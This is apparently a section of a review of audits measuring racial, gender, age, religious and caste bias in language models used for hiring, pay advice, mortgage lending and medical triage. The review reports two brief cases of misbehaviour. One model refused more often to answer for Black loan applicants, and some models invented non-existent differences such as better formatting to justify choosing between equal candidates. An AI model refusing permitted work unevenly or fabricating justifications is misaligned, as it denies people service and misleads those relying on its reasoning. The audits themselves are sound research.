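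However, the two versions differed in more than the candidate's gender. One candidate appeared as Mrs Emily Walker, an "understanding" professional and "people manager", and as Mr Ryan Allen, a "technical" professional and "technical lead". To separate the effect of the name line (name, honorific and pronouns) from that of the wording, the researchers took 300 résumés and also combined the male name line with the female-coded wording and the female name line with the male-coded wording. They ran this experiment on four models, since OpenAI had retired GPT-3.5. The table shows how much the male version of each part raised the estimate, as a percentage of the average for the original female versions.

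| Model | Name line, recruiter | Wording, recruiter | Name line, HR expert | Wording, HR expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −0.41 (n.s.) | +1.03 | −0.19 (n.s.) | +1.49 |
| DeepSeek | +1.47 | +1.03 | +0.45 (n.s.) | +1.51 |
| Llama | +1.33 | +2.34 | +1.99 | +1.68 |
| Mistral | +1.19 | +2.48 | +0.47 (n.s.) | +2.85 |

Male-coded wording raised the estimate in all eight cases, and a male name line did so in four. In those four, the name line accounted for 32% to 59% of the total gap. GPT-4o mini's gap came from the wording alone.

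The effect of the name line is the better measure of unequal treatment, because a name shouldn't affect pay, while some of the wording might reasonably do so, since the male phrases included "senior manager" and "board committee chair". A language model wrote the phrases, and the researchers didn't check how gendered they seem to human readers, so the experiment may overstate how differently real men and women describe themselves. But if women do use the female phrases more often, the wording will act as a proxy for gender and lower their pay estimates even after an employer removes their names.

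When the researchers told the models to base the estimate only on the name, while still showing them the whole application, the gap widened in eight of the ten combinations. Racial differences varied much more between models. In the recruiter role, 19 of 30 comparisons between groups of the same gender were significant for GPT-3.5 and none for Llama.

The study used GPT-3.5, from the first years of ChatGPT; GPT-4o mini, from 2024; and small open Llama and Mistral models from the same period. These are well behind current models, which may estimate salaries differently.

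The same five models also wrote a short recommendation for each candidate. They used a larger share of warm adjectives for the female versions, by 0.84 to 2.28 points, and a larger share of assertive ones for the male versions, by 0.33 to 2.09 points. Most of these differences came from the models repeating words already in the application. In the experiment with 300 résumés, changing only the name line significantly affected just one of 16 measures of warmth and assertiveness, with fewer assertive adjectives for the male name.

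The one result for a newer model also shows only small differences. In *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026) used 30 pairs of prompts to have ChatGPT-5.0 write letters for applicants for surgical training, changing only the name and pronouns within each pair. The letters for men and women didn't differ in length or on broad measures of language, but they differed slightly in some categories of words.

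### How the job advert changes the result

Most audits vary only the candidate, but Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, also varied the job advert. They wrote 20 pairs of adverts with the same job title. One advert in each pair used inclusive language, such as a welcome to candidates from under-represented backgrounds. The other asked for things like a "seamless cultural fit", which research on elite firms has linked to exclusion by race and class. Six small open models rated, from 1 to 10, how strongly they would recommend the job to a candidate whose race was given in the prompt.

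| Candidate's stated race or ethnicity | Inclusive advert | Exclusionary advert | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | −1.00 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | −2.20 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | −1.97 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 | −1.57 |

The racial gap was largest with the inclusive adverts, where white candidates scored the lowest of any group. Exclusionary wording lowered every group's scores. Black candidates' scores fell the most, which shrank their lead over white candidates from 1.29 points to 0.09. Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe this as a penalty for non-white candidates. Those candidates' scores did fall further than white candidates' scores, but on average this removed their advantage and didn't put them behind.

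The direction did change for one model, Mistral, which rated non-white candidates 1.27 points below white ones when the adverts were exclusionary. It also changed when the six models played job-seekers and rated their own interest in the job. Interest ratings for Black personas were 0.37 points higher than for white ones with inclusive adverts and 0.54 points lower with exclusionary adverts.

Gender showed a similar pattern in a separate set of 40 adverts, half with words such as "competitive" and "decisive" and half with words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". Women's average rating rose from 6.72 for the competitive adverts to 7.53 for the collaborative ones, while men's rose from 6.85 to 7.11. Men were therefore 0.13 points ahead for the competitive adverts, and women were 0.42 points ahead for the collaborative ones. Only the rise for women was significant, and the team didn't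 test the small male lead. The job titles also differed between the two halves, but women's ratings rose by nearly as much when the models saw the descriptions without the titles.

These effects are probably larger than they would be in real screening. Apart from race or gender, the candidate profile included only the fact that the person was looking for work, so a model had nothing else to connect with the advert. The task was also closer to recommending a job than to judging an applicant, and a job that openly welcomes under-represented candidates may suit them better. The experiment shows that the advert can change the size of a gap, and sometimes its direction, but measuring by how much would require a test with full résumés.

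### Do models pick the better-qualified candidate?

A screening tool that treats groups equally is of little use if it can't recognise the stronger applicant. Past hiring decisions don't reliably show who that was, because recruiters make mistakes and have biases too. Castleman, Shen and colleagues therefore constructed pairs of résumés in which the stronger candidate was known, in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026). They collected 186 job adverts and had language models write résumés that met every listed requirement. They then made weaker versions by removing one, two or three required qualifications, and stronger versions by adding preferred ones. Under their definition, one candidate is better than another if she has all of the other's relevant qualifications and at least one more.

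Nine models compared the candidates and could choose one or decline to choose. The table shows how often seven of them chose the better candidate. Each range covers résumés written by Claude and by Gemini.

| Model | One qualification apart | Three qualifications apart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 66–73% | 91–95% |
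| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

Most models' errors were nearly all refusals to choose. Only about a tenth of GPT-5's errors were wrong choices, so it picked the weaker candidate in roughly 1% to 2% of the pairs that differed by one qualification. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure was more than a fifth. However, employers might not let their software decline to choose. On anonymised real résumés from Reddit, the share of correct choices also fell by an average of nine percentage points.

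The team also gave the models pairs of equally qualified candidates, for which the right response was to decline to choose. On software engineering jobs, GPT-5 declined in 98% of pairs and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 99%, but Gemma 3 12B declined in only 37% and Llama 3.1 8B in 18%. Models sometimes acknowledged that the candidates were equal and then justified a choice with a difference that didn't exist, such as better formatting.

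Race and gender affected the models' choices mainly when the candidates were equally qualified. When one candidate was better qualified, the models overrated the weaker one at similar rates for every group. When the candidates were equal and an award or membership revealed their group, the models wrongly chose white men in 14% of cases and members of the other groups in 24% on average. When the models had to choose, they picked white men least often, although GPT-5's choices were nearly even. The disparities shrank or reversed for a sales job that required German.

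A bias that only matters when applicants are about equally qualified can still affect many people, because a popular vacancy attracts many such applicants. The test may also overstate how well the models judge résumés. The better résumé in each pair contained more of the items in the advert, so a model could do well by matching phrases. Castleman and colleagues treat a high score as necessary but not sufficient for a valid screening tool.

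### The pattern by task and model generation

The group a model favours depends partly on what it is asked to produce. The table shows which gender did better in audits that tested the same model or model family, though the exact versions differ between studies.

| Model or family | Yes or no | Score | Salary, from the name line alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Men, by 1.92 points | Women, by 0.45 out of 100 | Not measured |
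| GPT-4o mini | Women, by 1.85 points | Not tested | No detectable difference |
| DeepSeek | Women, by 2.12 points | Not tested | Men, by 1.47%, in one of two roles |
| Llama | Women, by 0.53 and 0.84 points | Women | Men, by 1.33% and 1.99% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, accepted men more often but gave women higher scores on a different task. The shift towards women since 2023 therefore can't be due only to newer models. For written descriptions, the gap seems to depend more on the wording of the application than on the candidate's name.

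The evidence that bias changed between model generations comes almost entirely from yes-or-no decisions, and it uses GPT-3.5 Turbo to represent all models from before 2024. Later models have tended to favour women and Black candidates in those decisions and in forced choices, though GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 mini are close to even. The salary results come mostly from models released in 2024 or earlier, so it is unclear whether newer models still favour men on pay. These audits also tested general-purpose models, whereas many employers buy screening software such as Workday's, which is the subject of a discrimination lawsuit in California.

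## What do audits of lending and other regulated decisions find?

Language models from 2023 and 2024 usually recommended worse mortgage terms when researchers told them the applicant was Black. Most newer models did not disadvantage Black candidates in interview decisions. The lending gaps were often larger than those between real borrowers with similar finances, which makes lending the clearest case of amplification in a decision task. The gaps shrank when a name was the only cue to race, and two audits from 2026 found no gap from names. Small models still denied many more applications when the prompt described the neighbourhood as mostly non-white. Medical results vary with the task and the cue, and a recent test of pain treatment found no racial gap.

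### What real lenders do

About half of US mortgage lenders report their applications under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, but they account for around 90% of mortgage lending, so researchers have a large human baseline. For conventional home-purchase loans in 2023, lenders denied 16.6% of Black applicants, 12.0% of Hispanic white applicants, 9.0% of Asian applicants and 5.8% of non-Hispanic white applicants, according to official figures cited by Agarwal and colleagues.

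Much of this difference reflects applicants' finances. In *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending*, Lewis-Faupel and Tenev (2024) analysed 4.1 million applications for standard home-purchase loans from 2018 and 2019. They compared each group with non-Hispanic white applicants, first overall and then among applicants to the same lender with similar credit scores, debts relative to income, and loans relative to the property's value. The table gives interest rates in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

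| Group | Denial gap, overall (points) | Denial gap, similar finances and same lender (points) | Rate gap, overall (basis points) | Rate gap, similar finances and same lender (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +8.4 | +2.7 | +17.8 | +1.0 |
| Hispanic | +4.6 | +1.6 | +21.2 | +2.0 |
| Asian | +3.4 | +1.7 | −12.9 | −8.3 |

The remaining gaps don't necessarily reflect discrimination, because lenders also consider things the data omit, such as savings. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2022), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, put the unexplained denial gap at one to two percentage points and attribute at least part of it to such unobserved risks. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev, however, calculate that even an omitted factor as predictive as the credit score couldn't explain the denial gaps. Hurtado and Sakong (2024), in *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, found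 that minority applicants had less access to loans than otherwise identical white applicants with the same bank and loan officer, but paid almost the same for them. A reasonable human baseline for Black applicants is therefore a denial gap of one to three percentage points and an interest rate gap close to zero.

### Models that know the applicant's race

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, took 1,000 real loan applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, one for every combination of stated race (Black or white) and credit score (640, 715 or 790). They had GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's leading model in early 2024, recommend approval or denial and an interest rate for each of the 6,000 versions.

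The model's approval rate was 8.5 percentage points lower for Black applicants than for white applicants, and the interest rates it recommended were 35 basis points higher. Labeling an applicant "Black" reduced the chance of approval about as much as lowering the credit score by 120 points, and raised the recommended rate about as much as lowering the score by 30 points. The gaps were wider for riskier loans. At a credit score of 654, the approval gap was 13.3 percentage points and the rate gap was 47 basis points. On an average loan of $334,000, a Black borrower with that score would pay about $35,700 more in interest over 30 years than an otherwise identical white borrower.

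The team repeated the test on seven other models ("n.s." again means not significant).

| Model | Approval rate, Black minus white (points) | Interest rate, Black minus white (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023 version) | −31.9 | +47.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024 version) | −8.3 | +36.5 |
| GPT-4 (2023 version) | +0.3 (n.s.) | +9.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | −8.5 | +35.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | −1.1 | +19.3 |
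| Claude 3 Opus | −9.8 | +23.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | Approved everyone | +6.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.3 (n.s.) | +23.7 |

All eight models recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants, but only five approved significantly fewer of them. An audit of approvals alone would have found no significant gap in the other three. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests AI agents in hiring, lending and medical triage, therefore records a price tier as well as the approval decision.

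Claude 3 Opus also refused to answer more often when the applicant was Black. It gave a usable answer within ten attempts for nearly all the white applicants but only 74% of the Black ones. In a real lending process, such a refusal could delay the application.

Bowen and colleagues don't expect lenders to use an off-the-shelf chatbot for underwriting, and all eight models they tested are now well behind current ones. The results are best read as evidence of what models of that generation did when they had the information.

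### Larger gaps than in past lending

GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap of 8.5 points between applicants who differed only in race is about three times the 2.7-point gap that remains between similar real applicants at the same lender. The model's gap is almost the same as the overall gap of 8.4 points between real Black and white applicants in 2018 and 2019, but those applicants also differed in their finances.

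Bowen and colleagues compared the model with lenders more closely by using the same loans for both. They took 1,000 approved mortgages from 2022, this time with the borrowers' actual races and credit scores, and asked GPT-4 Turbo to recommend interest rates. After adjusting for credit score, debt and the size of the loan relative to the property's value, they found that the real lenders had charged Black borrowers 3 basis points more, a gap that could be due to chance. The model amplified this gap only when the prompt included race. Its gap was 43 basis points with race included and 5.5 without, and the smaller figure could also be due to chance.

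The paper argues that risk can't justify the higher rates, because Black borrowers were not significantly more likely to fall behind on their payments. That evidence is weak because only about 6% of the borrowers were Black, judging from the published averages, and after adjustment their true delinquency rate could have been anywhere from 11 points lower to 6 points higher than that of other borrowers.

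In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik tested five open models from 2024 for amplification. They simulated 197 realistic mortgage applications, with details such as income, age, debts and credit score, and asked for an interest rate for each application, once with the applicant described as Black and once as white. In a second version, they replaced the stated race with a university, either Howard, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young, where fewer than 1% of students are Black.

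| Model | Extra rate for Black applicants, race stated (basis points) | Applications with a different rate, race stated | Extra rate for Howard graduates (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 22% | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32 | 17% | 16 |
| Mistral 7B | 14 | 23% | 1 |
| Command R | 23 | 35% | 12 |
| Command R+ | 16 | 42% | 12 |

The human baseline was a gap of 6.5 basis points, from an analysis of 2020 mortgages that adjusted for similar financial details. Four of the five models showed a larger gap when the prompt stated the applicant's race, and three did when it gave only the university. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev found a smaller human gap of 1 basis point, which all five models exceeded when the prompt stated race.

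These averages have no published margins of error, and the extra cost would fall unevenly across applicants. Llama 3.1 70B recommended different rates for only 34 of the 197 applications, so its average difference of 32 basis points implies an average of about 185 among those 34, or nearly two percentage points. The university comparison also suggests a difference in religion as well as race, because almost all Brigham Young students are affiliated with the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints.

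The direction of the gap was less consistent when the prompt gave only a credit score and a race. Llama 3.1 8B recommended rates 59 basis points higher for Black applicants than for white applicants, while Command R recommended rates 97 basis points lower. Mistral was more confident about approving Black applicants with low credit scores than white ones, yet it recommended higher rates for them. Its rates also depended on the race of the loan officer it was told to play. It charged Black applicants 31 basis points more than white applicants as a white officer and 37 less as a Black officer. When given a full application, it charged them 14 more as a white officer and 7 more as a Black officer. Tests with very little financial information therefore don't reliably show how a model would treat a complete application.

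Less direct cues had smaller effects. When Bowen and colleagues signalled race only through names, GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap fell to 1.3 percentage points and its interest rate gap fell to 10 basis points. When they compared the cities with the largest and smallest Black populations in each state, the interest rate gap was 6 basis points and they detected no gap in approvals.

More recent tests have not found that names affect models' decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave three open models 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the name and found no racial gap in approvals. Google's Gemma 3 12B, for example, approved 27.3% of applicants with white-coded names and 27.1% of those with Black-coded names. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, also found no significant effect of names in lending or medical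 triage. Lenders can also remove names before a model reads an application, but they need the property's location to assess a mortgage.

### The same applicant in a different neighbourhood

The audit by Agarwal and colleagues tested how much a home's neighbourhood matters. They collected 8,373 real loan applications from 2023 in California, Georgia, Illinois, New York and Texas, all for homes in census tracts (small statistical areas) where at least half the residents were Black or Hispanic, or at least 30% were Asian. They showed each application to the models twice, once with its real tract and once with a tract in the same metropolitan area that had a similar income level but was at least 70% white. The applicant's income, debts and loan stayed the same.

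Four small open models judged both versions under four sets of instructions, for 267,936 evaluations in total. The results below come from the basic prompt, which had no instruction to avoid bias. The team analysed the three groups separately in each of the five states, which gave 15 comparisons per model.

| Model | Average denial gap (points) | Largest significant gap (points) | Comparisons with significantly more denials for minority tracts | Comparisons with significantly more reasons per denial for minority tracts |
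|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0 | 20.6 | 15 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 13.6 | 13 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1 | 6.2 | 11 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.6 | 2.3 | 2 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama 3.1 8B denied 54.7% of applications with the real tract and 34.0% with the white tract. Extra training on financial text evidently did not remove the problem in Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a version of the same model. In the three models with clear gaps, Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods generally fared worse than Asian ones.

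Mistral denied applications at almost the same rate with the real tract, in a minority neighbourhood, as with a white one, but it gave more reasons for denying those with the real tract. Models had to choose their reasons for a denial from the nine standard ones that US lenders report. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, among applications Mistral denied both times, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons with the real tract and 2.56 with the white one. It chose "Other" for 51.3% of these applications with the real tract and 7.7% with the white one.

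Some of the reasons had no basis in the application. In the same New York comparison, Llama 3.1 8B cited insufficient collateral in 39.7% of denials with the real tract and 25.4% with the white one, although the loan was the same size relative to the property's value. Llama-Open-Finance-8B cited credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods in seven comparisons, although the prompt contained no credit history. Such reasons can mislead applicants about what to fix before they apply again. The reason "Other" gives them no information, which may also conflict with US rules on denial notices.

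The models don't seem to have copied these reasons from lenders. Agarwal and colleagues used the Jaccard similarity described earlier to compare the models' reasons with those the real lender gave for the same application. The average scores were only 0.21 to 0.40, and for three of the models they tended to be slightly lower with the real tract, so most of the extra reasons were not the lender's. Earlier research on real denials found that lenders cite collateral less often for applicants of colour than for comparable white applicants, the opposite of what the models did. Like lenders, however, the models used "Other" more often.

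These gaps are limited evidence about real lending. The prompt stated the percentage of minority residents, and an address alone could have a much smaller effect. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gaps here but showed none in Tripathy and Buckmann's test of names, which suggests that the choice of cue matters a great deal. But the two tests differed in other ways too, and only the names test gave the model credit scores.

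The prompt also stated the tract's income relative to the metropolitan area, and this figure could differ by up to 10% between the two versions. If the white tracts tended to be slightly richer, income would explain part of the gap. A difference that small probably can't account for 20 points, but ruling that out would require a test that changed only the minority percentage.

Real lenders had denied every application in the sample. These applicants were probably weaker than average, and Bowen and colleagues found larger racial gaps for riskier loans, so the gap across all applicants would probably be smaller. Because the lenders approved no one in the sample, their decisions contain no racial gap for comparison. The study therefore measures a departure from equal treatment and can't show whether language models amplify a gap in lenders' decisions.

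Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the public data lack credit scores, savings and employment history, which may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood. They also used a single prompt format instead of the one each model was trained on. The models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, date from 2024 or build on a 2024 model, and are far weaker than current ones. The audit is good evidence that some small models penalise applicants from neighbourhoods described as non-white, but it can't show how large the penalty would be in a lender's own system.

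Neighbourhood cues could also matter in tenant screening and insurance, since landlords and insurers often know an applicant's current address. None of these lending audits tested either use, and their results may not apply. Landlords judge whether someone will pay the rent, while insurers estimate the cost of future claims, for which location may be a legitimate factor. Measuring bias in these decisions would require separate paired audits that compare prices as well as acceptances.

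### Medical triage and treatment

Differences between groups are harder to interpret in medicine, because a patient's age or sex can change the likely diagnosis and extra treatment can do harm. In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency-department cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in how they described the patient's background. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises the results from more than 1.7 million answers.

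The models were more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental-health assessments when the case described the patient as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. According to that summary, they recommended mental-health assessments six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ subgroups as for other groups. They also recommended advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes. All nine models showed these patterns, and clinical guidelines didn't justify them. In lending, bias against Black applicants meant fewer approvals, but here it could mean more intervention, which doesn't benefit patients who don't need it.

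Other studies suggest that a patient's social circumstances may affect the advice more consistently than race does. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) describes an earlier triage audit that compared models' decisions with patients' later outcomes. Mentions of psychiatric history, homelessness or substance use led to harmful changes in priority, but race, language and insurance status did not. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care by Chinese large language models* tested three Chinese models and did find an effect of insurance. One of the models, Qwen, recommended transferring uninsured patients more often and gave lower estimates of women's need for pain medication.

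Some apparent bias in triage is probably noise. In an earlier audit by Young and Matthews, changing only the patient's gender changed the triage decision in 9.9% to 43.8% of cases, depending on the model. But models can also give different answers to the same prompt. In another study Young and Matthews cite, this happened in 2.5% to 23.7% of repeated runs across six models. The two studies tested different tasks, so subtracting one rate from the other wouldn't isolate the effect of gender. An audit needs to repeat the same prompt to measure how much of the difference is due to gender.

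*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, describes bias in these models as pervasive. In one example, GPT-3.5 Turbo predicted a death rate of 56.5% for white patients and up to 62.3% for Black patients. Real death rates may differ between groups, so a difference in predicted outcomes isn't the same as unequal care. The difference becomes harmful if a hospital uses the prediction to decide who gets treatment.

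Pain treatment is a useful test because the human baseline is well documented. US clinicians undertreat pain in racial and ethnic minority patients compared with white patients. In one emergency-department study, men and women reported similar pain, but 56% of the men and 45% of the women received an opioid. GPT-2 and GPT-3, which predate modern post-training, also showed significant differences between groups in a test based on 50 pain cases written by clinicians.

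Young and Matthews found no such differences in newer models. They tested 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the same clinician-written cases and on six new ones. They ran each case with patients of four races and two sexes, either stating race and sex outright or suggesting them with a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a white male patient was significant after correction for the number of tests. For estimated pain, the results also ruled out any gap of more than one point on a ten-point scale.

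The results for opioids are less certain. In an initial study with four open models, Young and Matthews could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions, so they could have missed a gap as large as the one between men and women in the emergency-department study. The choice of model affected decisions much more than race or sex did. The share of answers that gave the white male patient the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% depending on the model and its settings, although differences in software and prompt format may explain some of that variation.

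## What is known about age and religion?

Recent open language models choose older applicants for interviews less often than younger ones with the same listed jobs and skills. There is less evidence on religion, and it is inconsistent. Most audits of hiring by language models test race and gender, as Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona note in *Monocultural Biases* (2026), although human employers discriminate on other grounds too. *Before a Human Reads the Name* cites a review of nearly all the experiments with fictitious applications published between 2005 and 2020. The review found that discrimination against older candidates was at least as severe as discrimination against ethnic minorities.

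### Why most audits leave them out

Names, the usual cue in these audits, are a weak signal of age. When Wang and colleagues had models fill in people's politics, they also varied the person's generation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described 26% of Baby Boomers as conservative when only a name suggested their age, and 90% when the prompt stated their generation. Llama 3.1 70B treated the generations similarly when given only names, but described every Baby Boomer as conservative when the prompt stated their generation.

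A graduation year is a clearer cue, but it is hard to change on its own. Someone who graduated in 1992 normally has 20 more years of experience than someone who graduated in 2012. If the auditor adds that experience, the two applicants are no longer equally qualified. Without it, the older applicant seems to have achieved less in a longer career. Gao and colleagues avoided the problem by giving both candidates in each pair the same age.

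Religious bias is hard to measure because few applicants state their religion, and a name that suggests a religion usually suggests an ethnicity as well. If a model marks down an applicant called Mohammed, a test based on names can't show whether religion or ethnicity mattered.

### An age gap that the census doesn't show

The largest study of age stereotypes compares official statistics with how women and men appear online. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) analysed nearly 1.4 million images and videos from sources including Google, Wikipedia and YouTube. Women appeared younger than men in every dataset. Some datasets recorded the true ages of celebrities, so the result doesn't depend only on how old people look. On the film database IMDb, for example, the women were 6.5 years younger than the men on average.

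US census data show no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce. In the production and service industries, women were older than men in every census year examined, but Google Images showed the men as older. Nine language models also associated women with youth. In GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, social roles more strongly associated with men were also more strongly associated with old age (a correlation of 0.87).

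Such images can also change what people believe. In an experiment with 459 Americans, some participants searched Google for pictures of occupations and then estimated the average age of people in each occupation. Their estimates were about 5.5 years lower when they had picked an image of a woman rather than a man.

Guilbeault and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write résumés in June 2024 to see whether a chatbot would make the same assumption. They used 54 occupations and 16 names for each gender, matched on characteristics such as popularity, ethnicity and perceived age. They requested 20 résumés for each combination, for a total of 34,560. The women were on average 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less relevant experience. When the prompt gave no name, the applicants fell between the two.

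The model then scored each résumé from 1 to 100. Older applicants tended to score higher, but age alone accounted for only about 7% of the variation in scores. Each extra year raised men's scores by 0.04 points more than women's, a difference of about 1.2 points over 30 years. Older men received the highest scores, while young women scored higher than young men.

The writing stage is better evidence of bias than the scoring stage because only the name differed between requests, so the age gap came from the model itself. By the scoring stage, the résumés had different contents, and the model may have rewarded experience instead of age. Stanford University's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women* reports that older men got higher ratings even though their résumés were based on the same initial information as the women's. But the shared information was only the request used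 to generate the résumés, so the scores don't show how the model would rate a man and a woman with identical records.

The age gap between women and men is an unusually clear case of amplification, because labour statistics and equal treatment both imply a gap of about zero. Researchers can also check age as a number, unlike competence or intelligence. However, the gap may not be amplification relative to the training text, because a model trained on sources in which women appear younger may only be reproducing that pattern.

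The comparison with the workforce is still limited because the team had no census data on age by gender within each occupation, so it compared whole industries. Women may be younger than men in some professions that they entered in large numbers only recently, which could explain part of the age gap in the résumés.

### Older applicants with the same record

Bone and colleagues tested the effect of age in hiring by changing candidates' graduation dates. They built 760 pairs of candidates for jobs in 76 occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree, and asked a model which candidate to interview from each pair. One candidate in each pair appeared in eight versions, which combined a Black or white name, a male or female name, and a graduation date implying an age of 22 to 35 or 45 to 58. The model judged each version 20 times, with the candidates' order reversed in half of the trials.

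All ten post-trained models chose the older versions of applicants less often, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points. The study also tested each model before post-training and found that post-training widened the age gap in eight of the ten. On average, post-training lowered the callback rate for older applicants by 3.6 points relative to younger ones. The gap grew most in IBM's Granite 4, from zero to 10 points. Saved versions of an OLMo model suggest that most of the increase came from training on example answers, the stage that also most improved the model's ability to choose candidates by their qualifications.

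These models are small enough to run on a single high-end chip, so the results may not apply to the leading commercial ones. The profiles were also much less detailed than real résumés. The graduation date changed while the listed jobs and skills stayed the same, so some of the penalty could be because older candidates seemed to have done little for their age. Guilbeault and colleagues may have found higher scores for older applicants because the résumés in their study gave those applicants more experience. A model may value experience and still penalise age when experience is equal. In the study by Tamkin and colleagues described earlier, Anthropic's Claude 2.0 also gave people over 60 a lower probability of a favourable decision.

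A small age penalty matters more if every employer's model applies it. Bone and colleagues counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them in fewer than half of the trials. Post-training raised the share of excluded candidates from 5.6% to 17.3%. The share would have been about 1% if the models had chosen independently and at random, and about half if they had agreed completely, because each choice has one loser. Most of the increase came from greater agreement about qualifications, but 20.1% of the older versions of candidates were excluded, compared with 14.5% of the younger ones.

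Models' stated opinions give the opposite impression. *BiasLab* (2026) had ten models judge statements about whether organisations benefit more from hiring younger or older workers. Nine leaned towards older workers, though mostly only slightly. All ten firmly rejected the statement favouring younger workers, but their support for the reverse statement was much weaker. They may have been reluctant to endorse an openly ageist claim, and could still choose the younger of two applicants.

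There is much less evidence on age in lending. The earlier mortgage audits that Agarwal and colleagues describe all test race. Tamkin and colleagues varied age in questions that included loans, but their average covers many unrelated decisions, so it can't show the size of any age gap in credit.

### From GPT-3 to current models on religion

The best-known finding on religion is about GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT. In 2021, Abid, Farooqi and Zou had it continue the sentence "Two Muslims walked into a". About 66% of the continuations were violent, according to the summary in *MIRAGE* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026). In a separate test of analogies, GPT-3 linked Muslims with terrorists in 23% of cases. The rate for Muslims was far higher than for any other religious group in the study.

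What has happened since is less clear. *MIRAGE* sets out a test that changes only the person's religion. Its tasks include screening job applicants, assessing loans and summarising refugees' claims. However, a label on its main results table describes the numbers as illustrative placeholders, so its conclusions about newer models aren't yet usable evidence. Bai and colleagues' study of chatbots, described earlier, found some stereotyped associations about religion.

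Models from 2024 also assigned religions in stereotyped ways. In the study by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o mini assigned Buddhism to 98% of people described as Asian, and Llama 3.1 70B assigned Christianity to everyone described as Black or Hispanic. When names were the only clue to race, however, the four models assigned Islam to 40% to 50% of the people with Black names. This inconsistency is another reason to be wary of names as a cue to religion.

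The evidence is thinnest for decisions. *Before a Human Reads the Name* notes that studies of language models rarely include Arab applicants or people from countries with large Muslim populations, although field experiments have found that employers discriminate against both. Results from US names also can't show how a model would respond to a headscarf in an application photograph or a religious charity on a European CV.

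### Religion and caste in advice on pay

The broadest recent test of religion in advice comes from India. It also covers caste, a hereditary ranking of social groups that still affects work and pay there. Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026), in *RupeeBias*, asked nine models what salary, raise, counter-offer or freelance price a technology worker should expect or request. The 39,150 prompts were in English and in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Some stated one of 24 castes or 12 religious identities, while the worker's qualifications stayed the same. For two answers $S_a$ and $S_b$ that differ only in the stated identity, the gap is:

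$$\Delta\% = \frac{|S_a - S_b|}{(S_a+S_b)/2} \times 100$$

The table shows the average gap for English prompts, along with Kendall's W, which measures how consistently a model ranks the groups across prompts. A value of 1 means the order never changes, and values near 0 mean almost no consistent order.

| Model | Gap, religion | Gap, caste | Consistency, religion | Consistency, caste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
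| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.6% | 8.1% | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11.8% | 12.5% | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.2% | 10.5% | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.3% | 19.4% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 27.2% | 27.4% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Sarvam 105B | 41.5% | 38.3% | 0.07 (n.s.) | 0.09 (n.s.) |

Random variation also raises these gaps, because the formula ignores their direction. Suppose a model suggests either ₹800,000 or ₹1,000,000 with equal probability, regardless of who asks. Half of all pairs would then differ by 22%, for an average gap of 11%, even though the model favoured no one. The team set the temperature to 0, which reduces such variation, but small changes in a prompt can still alter a model's answers unpredictably.

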